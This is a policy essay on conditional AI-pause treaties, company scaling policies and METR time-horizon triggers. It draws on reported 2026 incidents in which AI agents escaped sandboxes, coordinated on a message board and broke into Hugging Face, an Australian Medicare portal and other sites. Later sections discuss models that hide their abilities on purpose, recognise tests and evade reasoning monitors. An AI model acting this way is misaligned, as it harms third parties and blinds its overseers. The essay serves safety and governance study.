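| Anthropic, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy | May lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at High; safeguards during development at Critical | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
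| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay in two situations only | No duty to delay if a close rival cannot show that it is safe |

Neither duty applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, even though that is when pause advocates most want a halt.

Anthropic says it changed the policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased and that the industry lacked effective regulation.

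Anthropic clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, said the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Companies did interrupt some of their work in 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a delayed release. But being free to pause does not commit a company to pausing, and a treaty is supposed to provide that commitment.

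One threshold in the revised policy concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic counts it as met if AI doubles the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. If a normal year multiplied effective computation (computing power adjusted for better methods) by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

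The evaluation group METR had already calculated that figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

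Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The policy calls for detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security research, more tests of its models and safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this stage make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but does not commit to doing so alone. Its 2023 policy would have required it to stop, but only if its protections were not ready.

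### Three ways a promise could help a race

The legitimacy objection combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One objection is that a company's promise to stop later leads people to accept conduct now that they would otherwise condemn. To support this, critics would have to show that the promise won over employees, investors or officials who would otherwise have stayed away. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter from November 2026, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. Its signatories include Tegmark and MIRI president Nate Soares, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development.

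Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has confirmed part of the accusation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of its responsible practices. He believes this makes the whole industry safer, because he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic's reputation may both help it race and lead its competitors to copy some of its precautions.

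The evidence about investors is harder to interpret. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market launch on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which led the open letter. Investors bought in nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so either the promise never mattered to them or the company's reputation outlasted it. Only the second explanation helps the pause advocates' case. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose on news of the delayed release, which at least suggests that looking cautious doesn't put investors off. A survey comparing how recruits and investors treat companies with strong and weak promises would be much better evidence.

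Pause advocates also claim that company promises reduce the political demand for a stop. Evidence for this would include lawmakers who rejected a halt because companies already had policies, or campaigns that faded once the policies appeared. When Amodei explained Anthropic's policy on a podcast in October 2023, he presented it as a moderate alternative to an indefinite pause, which he called an "extreme position" that made little sense to him.

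Later events only partly support this claim. GovAI reports that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so the policies did lead to regulation, as Hubinger had hoped. But California's law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and does not require them to stop training at any particular level of capability. A pause advocate could say that lawmakers had put their effort into making companies publish their policies, while a proponent could say that there would have been no law without those policies. The polls that PauseAI cites suggest that public support for a pause has not disappeared.

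The remaining claim is that promises make continuing the default, so anyone who wants to stop has to justify it. If this is right, companies should tend to change the test when it gets in the way of development. Anthropic's record contains several examples. Its first policy automatically required stronger protections once a model could copy itself and survive independently. In 2024 the company decided that reaching this point should instead lead to more tests and faster work on those protections. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below.

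In early 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. On February 10 it acknowledged that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026), and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

That timing doesn't prove a motive. Anthropic had committed to publishing reports on the danger of sabotage by its models even though it did not think they had crossed the threshold, and its reasons for the other changes may well be right. Testing every three months, for example, had led its staff to run frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as new thresholds for AI research and weapons. But Anthropic did not have to stop training while it rewrote the rules. If a company can continue while it works out what its promise means, any uncertainty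 about the promise favours continuing. This is the best-supported part of the legitimacy objection because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

### If a treaty also binds the rivals

Proponents of a conditional treaty can answer that these promises failed because companies made them alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both included exceptions that depend on what competitors do, and a treaty would bind those competitors too. A 2025 comment on Hubinger's post similarly concludes that voluntary RSPs are not "pauses done right", but that RSPs enforced through international regulation might be. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if outside bodies judged the safety arguments of all leading developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

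This is a good answer to the reason Anthropic gave in February 2026. Like the two governments in Carlsmith's example, a company whose rivals also had to stop could keep its promise without handing the lead to somebody less careful. But it would have to trust that its rivals were complying, and a treaty may have exceptions of its own. A government could use the withdrawal clause in Finke's proposed agreement much as OpenAI could use its provision on rivals, although the government would need such a clause only for countries that had not joined.

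Binding a company's rivals does much less to answer the claim that a promise to stop gives permission to race. A company that complied with a dormant treaty could advertise its compliance, and the approval of several governments would help its reputation more than a policy it had written itself. Proponents can reply that the reputation would also be better deserved, since public institutes would run the tests and the company could not cancel the promise. That is true if the institutes are competent and know when they must act. If the trigger stays as vague as it is in the 2025 provisions, companies could gain the reputation without accepting much constraint.

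A treaty might also weaken the demand for a stop more than company policies have, because politicians who had signed one could say they had dealt with the problem. Its value to pause advocates depends on how governments use the time before the trigger. If they count chips, train inspectors and practise a halt, they will be better able to stop AI development than they were before they signed. Company policies have produced no such inspectors. If a treaty postponed this work until the trigger, pause advocates would have little more than another promise.

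The treaty's supporters respond least convincingly to criticism of the presumption in favour of continuing. Anthropic changed its tests in 2024 and 2025 because it found that some thresholds were in the wrong place and some tests did not work well, and competitors had little to do with it. The institutes under a treaty would find the same problems. They would also have to revise their thresholds while companies waited to train the next model, and governments with leading AI companies would have reasons to prefer looser ones.

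The treaty's rules could counter this if they required unanimous agreement to loosen a threshold and halted training above it while members disagreed. Hubinger's political argument supports writing these rules early, because governments will accept a strict condition more readily while it requires no sacrifice from them. Anthropic's revision shows how such a condition can disappear as the sacrifice gets closer. Opponents of regulation would object that a single member could then prolong a halt just by refusing to agree.

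## MIRI's draft treaty, and the objection that warnings come too late

Anthropic's promise to pause did not last until it was needed, and a government's promise might not either. In 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drafted a detailed alternative to a conditional treaty. Its fifteen articles would avoid this problem by limiting AI from the start. In the draft, they also explain why they do not expect a clear warning in time.

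### Limits that apply at once

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets rules for training runs based on how much computation they use. Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit the training code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP unless its technical body grants an exception for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

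By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can stop people from improving them much, so the draft sets a separate limit for existing models, prohibiting further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Members would enforce these limits by putting AI chips where inspectors can watch them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip used for AI) would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a forbidden run on a small hidden cluster would be possible but very slow. Members would have 120 days to find larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

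A limit on computation would not hold for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite about the same rate of progress as Carlsmith, with the computation needed for a given capability falling threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10^22 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 achieves now, and developers could train just below 10^22 without telling anyone. A single invention can also match years of ordinary progress. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, which would otherwise take roughly two years.

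The draft therefore bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher has called this part of the plan one of its weak points, because a few people with ordinary computers can hide forbidden research much more easily than a company can hide a data centre.

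The United States and China would jointly govern the treaty, each with a veto. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and other conditions are met. They also acknowledge serious drawbacks: people would lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring to control their citizens. A conditional treaty would postpone most of these drawbacks and perhaps avoid them altogether, which is its main appeal to anyone who doubts that the danger is near.

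### Why MIRI rejects a later shutdown

An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In a footnote, the drafters address governments that might prefer to prepare for a shutdown without starting one, which is close to what a conditional treaty does. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". They add that MIRI is working on proposals for such governments anyway.

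The 2025 paper gives more practical reasons. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, stopping the training of new ones is not enough. Anyone with a copy can run it, so governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they build it, which is much more intrusive. A model that can do AI research could also find more efficient methods, which would undermine the limits on chips. By then there would also be more chips in more places, and governments might have built secret data centres.

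Proponents of a conditional treaty can partly answer this objection by having members register their chips as soon as they sign. But algorithms would still improve before the duty to halt is triggered. After three years at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer would need one twenty-seventh of the computation to get the same result. Inspectors would then have to look for a cluster of about 370 chips instead of 10,000. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could find 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Waiting therefore makes a halt harder to enforce even if the warning comes in time. MIRI makes the same point about countries outside the treaty, where research could continue during the delay.

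The objection that warnings come too late covers several problems. There may be no warning sign that everyone accepts, or the sign may appear only after the danger does. Governments may respond too slowly to a sign they do accept, and a capable AI system may hide the sign from them. A conditional treaty can deal with some of these problems much better than others.

### Nobody has agreed what would count as a warning

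Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" makes the best-known case that no accepted warning sign would appear. He described a 1960s experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that even when people have already seen smoke, a fire alarm lets them leave without fear of looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too.

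He did not expect any event to do the same for AGI, and he did not think experts would do so either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety. He did not discuss treaties, but his argument partly supports one. If governments had agreed in advance that a certain test result meant they must stop, that result would work as a fire alarm, because no government would have to wonder whether the others were taking it seriously. No such agreement covered the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. But neither Barten's article nor the 2025 provisions name a result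 that would require a stop, so the complaint that no agreed sign exists is correct for those two proposals.

The objection is weaker against conditional treaties in general, because governments can agree on a warning sign without knowing exactly where danger begins. MIRI's own limits work this way. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limited computation, which developers can estimate in advance. They describe their numbers as guesses. Members of a conditional treaty could also choose a number they knew to be imperfect.

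MIRI's draft contains a small conditional halt. If monitoring of a permitted run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it thinks they are safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome", so the trigger is about as vague as the "unacceptable risk" in the provisions by Scholefield and colleagues. Either the American or the Chinese government could also veto the order. A mistake would matter less, though, because the models are small and the ban on larger ones stays in force. A conditional treaty depends on the kind of judgement that MIRI uses as a backup to fixed limits.

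### What a time horizon measures

METR publishes one measure that governments might use as a sign, called the time horizon. Its staff give the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and to people with the relevant skills, and record how long the people take. A model has a time horizon of eight hours if it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, although the model may need only minutes.

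In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is possible because few people have attempted the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and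 had estimated the rest. Uncertainty about the level is a problem for a treaty because a trigger normally depends on it.

The link between a horizon and danger is even less clear. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At a success rate of 80%, Naam found that the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If real work followed METR's trend with a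 delay, those gaps would mean a delay of about a year and a half.

A model that completes each step of a ten-step plan half the time will complete the whole plan about once in 1,000 attempts. That would be useless to a business, but a system trying to escape human control might need only one success, and it might be able to make thousands of attempts. The horizon is also what Hubinger called a capability evaluation, so it does not measure whether a model would resist correction. Nobody has shown that loss of control becomes likely at any particular horizon.

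### How early the trigger would have to be

Even so, time horizons give a rough idea of how much AI could advance between a warning and a halt. If the horizon doubles every d months, then during a delay of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T / d).

With d = 3.6 and T = 6, the factor is about 3.2. If the best model has a 100-hour horizon on the day of the warning, developers could have one with a horizon of about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, by the day of the halt.

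| Delay between sign and halt | What might take that long | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A decision by a trigger body that has rehearsed it | 1.2 times |
| 120 days | Finding and declaring chips, on the timetable in MIRI's draft | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | Disputed tests, followed by slow enforcement | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | Passing new national laws | 10 times |
| 9 years | Negotiating a treaty like START | About 1 billion times |

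The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing START, the 1991 treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. Nobody should expect METR's trend to continue for nine years, but the last row shows why governments cannot wait for a warning before they start to negotiate. Barten gave the same reason for signing a treaty in advance. If members also use the dormant period to prepare for a halt, the delay could shrink to a month or two. The slowness of governments is therefore a reason to sign a treaty early, but it does not favour MIRI's kind over a conditional one. MIRI's treaty would also need years of negotiation unless governments became much more alarmed, and AI development would continue in the meantime.

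Some delay would remain, because members may disagree about whether the sign has appeared. MIRI's two versions resolve such disputes differently. In the version on the book's website, the agency's head could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, and a council of 15 countries would then decide by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The 2025 paper keeps the emergency power, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The two governments might be more willing to sign this later version, but either could end an emergency measure by withholding approval.

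Proponents can allow for the remaining delay by setting the trigger early. If members think danger begins at a horizon of 320 hours and expect to need six months to stop, they should set the trigger at about 100 hours. This margin also addresses much of the complaint that the sign appears only after the danger, since the model that reaches the trigger is not yet dangerous.

However, a cautious margin also has to cover the time between tests and errors in measurement. If the institutes test models every three months, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Together with the delay in stopping, that makes nine months, during which the horizon would grow by a factor of 5.7. Multiplying by 2.3 for the possible error in METR's measurements gives a margin of 13, so the trigger for a danger at 320 hours would be about 25 hours, which public models have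 already passed. A treaty with this trigger would require a halt on the day it took effect. Pause advocates want such a halt, and opponents of regulation suspect that a conditional treaty would impose one.

If danger instead began at 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the same margin would put the trigger at around 154 hours, which models would reach in about nine months on METR's trend. The choice between a conditional treaty and an immediate halt therefore depends heavily on where members think danger begins, which is the number they know least about. Naam's findings would support a later trigger, because they suggest models do much worse in practice than on METR's tasks. A government that feared a sudden jump in ability would want an earlier trigger.

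The margin also depends on the pace of progress, which can change. In March 2025, METR found that the doubling time had been about seven months over the previous six years. Members who relied on that figure would have allowed for horizons to grow 1.8 times in six months, when they needed to allow for 3.2 times. AI research by AI systems could shorten the doubling time again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a recent speed-up at Anthropic of about two times. METR put it between 1.3 and 3 times and thought that AI's own research probably explained most of it. If the doubling time fell by half to 1.8 months, horizons would grow tenfold during a six-month delay.

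If progress accelerated steadily, members could recalculate the trigger after each round of tests. That would not work for an invention as important as the transformer, because it might take models past both the trigger and the danger level between tests. In that case, the objection that the warning comes too late still holds. Scher and colleagues admit that such an invention would also threaten their own agreement, and their draft bans research to make one less likely. A conditional treaty would leave that research legal until the trigger was reached, so it accepts more of this risk in return for the benefits of continued progress.

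### A model that hides the sign

These calculations assume that a model does its best when tested. A sufficiently capable model might do badly on purpose if it worked out that a good result would lead to a halt. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. That is some evidence that models can deceive people, but it does not show that any model has hidden its abilities to avoid a treaty.

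If a model with a real horizon of 162 hours deliberately performed as though its horizon were 27 hours, it would conceal about nine months of progress at METR's rate. Members could widen the margin to allow for this, but they would not know by how much. The problem would be worst with the most capable models, because they would be the best at deception and the most dangerous if it worked.

Proponents have three partial replies. The trigger could depend on computation as well as test results, since a model cannot change how much computation its developer used to train it. Testers could also check whether scores suddenly stop rising while developers keep adding computation. Earlier models would have been less able to deceive them, so a sudden stop would give the institutes a reason to investigate. The treaty could also place the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil propose,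 so that a low score would not be enough to let training continue.

Each reply makes a conditional treaty more like MIRI's. A trigger based on computation is a fixed limit like MIRI's, but higher, and members would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. A flat trend could mean that progress had really slowed, as companies would argue, and a government that halted training on suspicion alone would have very little evidence for doing so. A duty to prove the most capable models safe without relying on test scores would be almost as strict as a ban.

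Hidden abilities are therefore harder for a conditional treaty to deal with than slow governments or the lack of an agreed warning sign. MIRI's limits apply regardless of how a model behaves in a test, but they rely on governments being honest about their chips and research.

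## What the AI incidents of 2026 set in motion

A conditional treaty assumes that somebody will notice a sign of danger and act on it. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, repeatedly entered systems without permission. Their developers took between 15 minutes and about two months to find out, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training.

### How long it took to notice

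The largest incident began on May 12, when an agent in training at OpenAI left a message on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI kept its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that restrict what a model can reach, but many of the sandboxes shared this server, which agents came to use as a message board. On May 26 an agent used the same server to reach the internet.

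One OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how much it mattered. On July 4 heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. It then restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

One of the tests, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for answers elsewhere. From July 10 they used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. Most agents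 already had the right answer. They kept going because the published version of the test also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version lacked this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A security alert reached OpenAI's staff on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

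Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on June 19, local time, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It waited another 29 days to email the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

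The institute therefore heard about it 92 days after it happened, long enough for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 1.8 at METR's rate. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, had published advice about the Hugging Face incident on July 24. At that time, nobody in the government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system five weeks earlier.

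Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations in September, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) argued that the rhetoric went beyond the evidence, since the portal exists to publish statistics. It also noted that OpenAI's public account did not confirm Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to the server, though OpenAI's email to the agency had mentioned a small test file. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

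By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30. Some of its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, described further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one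 model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI detected its September incident much faster. It had confined an agent to a stored copy of the web for training on a search task, but on September 20 the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch meant to stop the agent failed.

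| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Others learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 (agency), September 24 (public) | Government taskforce and review |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From July 10, with early signs in May | July 19 | July 21 | Two-week pause of some training |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Up to two months later | October 9 (public) | No live internet in internal evaluations |
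| OpenAI, public chatbot | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | September 25 | Pause until October 1 |

METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that outside testers had found gaps in the company's monitoring, so one fast response does not show that companies now catch everything.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI decided on both pauses itself. Right after the July incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued afterwards, but the largest planned run stayed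 on hold.

OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in, but it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra once it thought the model might be Critical, which is some evidence that an if-then commitment can influence a company. But the company chose how long to pause and what to exempt.

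Before work could resume, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for code that models write and put more barriers between risky work and the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models. OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that sets off a severe alarm if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is a small conditional halt, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Miotti and Wasil recommend.

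The September pause covered more. OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent had escaped, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the company's other public services were unaffected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates as September 20 to October 1.

OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences again to look for other gaps. It abandoned the original run and moved frontier training entirely offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences, and how they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

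OpenAI's explanation of the September pause gives proponents of safety cases some useful evidence. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitors caught it. Because OpenAI had written both assumptions down, it could identify which one had failed and what to fix. However, OpenAI had also judged the training safe enough to start because of the same safety case.

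Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, responded differently. It argued in August that its most capable models did not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios. 千龙网 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

### Whether an institute would have ordered a halt

Barten's treaty calls for a halt when AI comes too close to loss of control. The July incident is the best test of that wording, and an institute could reasonably have decided that it came too close. OpenAI's staff had not lost control in the sense that they could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, and they locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible. But the agents had used their second message board for 11 days without anyone stopping them, and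 on July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster that ran OpenAI's virtual machines. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that current models could cause a loss of control.

The effect of a halt would have depended on which version of the treaty was in force. Under the 2025 provisions, it would have covered only the offending model, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Under the 2024 version, it would have covered potentially unsafe training at every American company. An institute seems very unlikely to have ordered the broader halt in July. The agents had taken credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had got into four other services, but nobody had suffered lasting harm.

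The other incidents would have given an institute less to act on. By the time Australia's institute heard about the Medicare incident, OpenAI had completed one pause and was about to begin another. The 19 cases were more worrying together than separately, but nobody outside OpenAI could see them together until October.

Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI credited the institute with identifying and investigating the activity and sharing the details. So a public body can catch this behaviour when it runs the tests. But the institute had no power to order a halt,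 and nobody knows whether it would have used that power.

A precise trigger would have removed much of this doubt, but its effect would have depended on which event governments chose. Readers can date several candidate events from the published timelines.

| Possible trigger | Met by | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training reaches the internet without permission | May 26 | Late May, but only in one team |
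| An agent breaks into another organisation's system | June 19 | July 20, from the Hugging Face case |
| Agents gain administrator control of a company server | June 26 | By July 8 |
| Agents gain administrator control of a research cluster | July 19 | July 19 |
| People can no longer stop the system | Not met | |

If unauthorised internet access had been the trigger, members would have had to halt in May over an agent that had harmed nobody, and again in July and September. The companies, at least, would see that as enough false alarms to drive members out of the treaty. If the trigger had been people losing the ability to stop a system, the treaty would have had no effect all year, and a halt at that point might be useless anyway. A break-in at another organisation looks like a better trigger. It is definite and serious, and the victim may discover it even if the developer does not. Hugging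 Face discovered its break-in itself, whereas Services Australia learned of its own only when OpenAI emailed.

Any such trigger also needs a reporting deadline. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia, and if a treaty allowed the same delay, the institutes would get their evidence a month late.

### When a model recognises a test

The institutes in Barten's treaty would rely mostly on evaluations, which are harder to trust with newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

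Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction m of real tasks, recognises a test with probability a, and always behaves well when it does. The institute will then measure a rate of misbehaviour of

(1 − a) × m.

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. A treaty that required a halt above a measured rate of 1% would stop the first model and let the second continue, and the institute would record a tenfold improvement in safety. The institute could correct the figure if it knew what share of tests a model recognises, but that share is hard to measure when the model does not write down that it suspects a test.

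Conversely, if a model attacks a real company because it thinks the target is part of an exercise, the result may exaggerate how dangerous the model would be elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. To check whether this explained the attack, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. That was one transcript, but it suggests that confusion does not fully explain the behaviour.

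In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not caught. Governments could therefore base a treaty's trigger on incidents in real use as well as on test scores. A model that recognises tests would find it harder to avoid incidents through months of ordinary work than to pass those tests, but an incident would count only if the company found and reported it.

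### What each side can take from 2026

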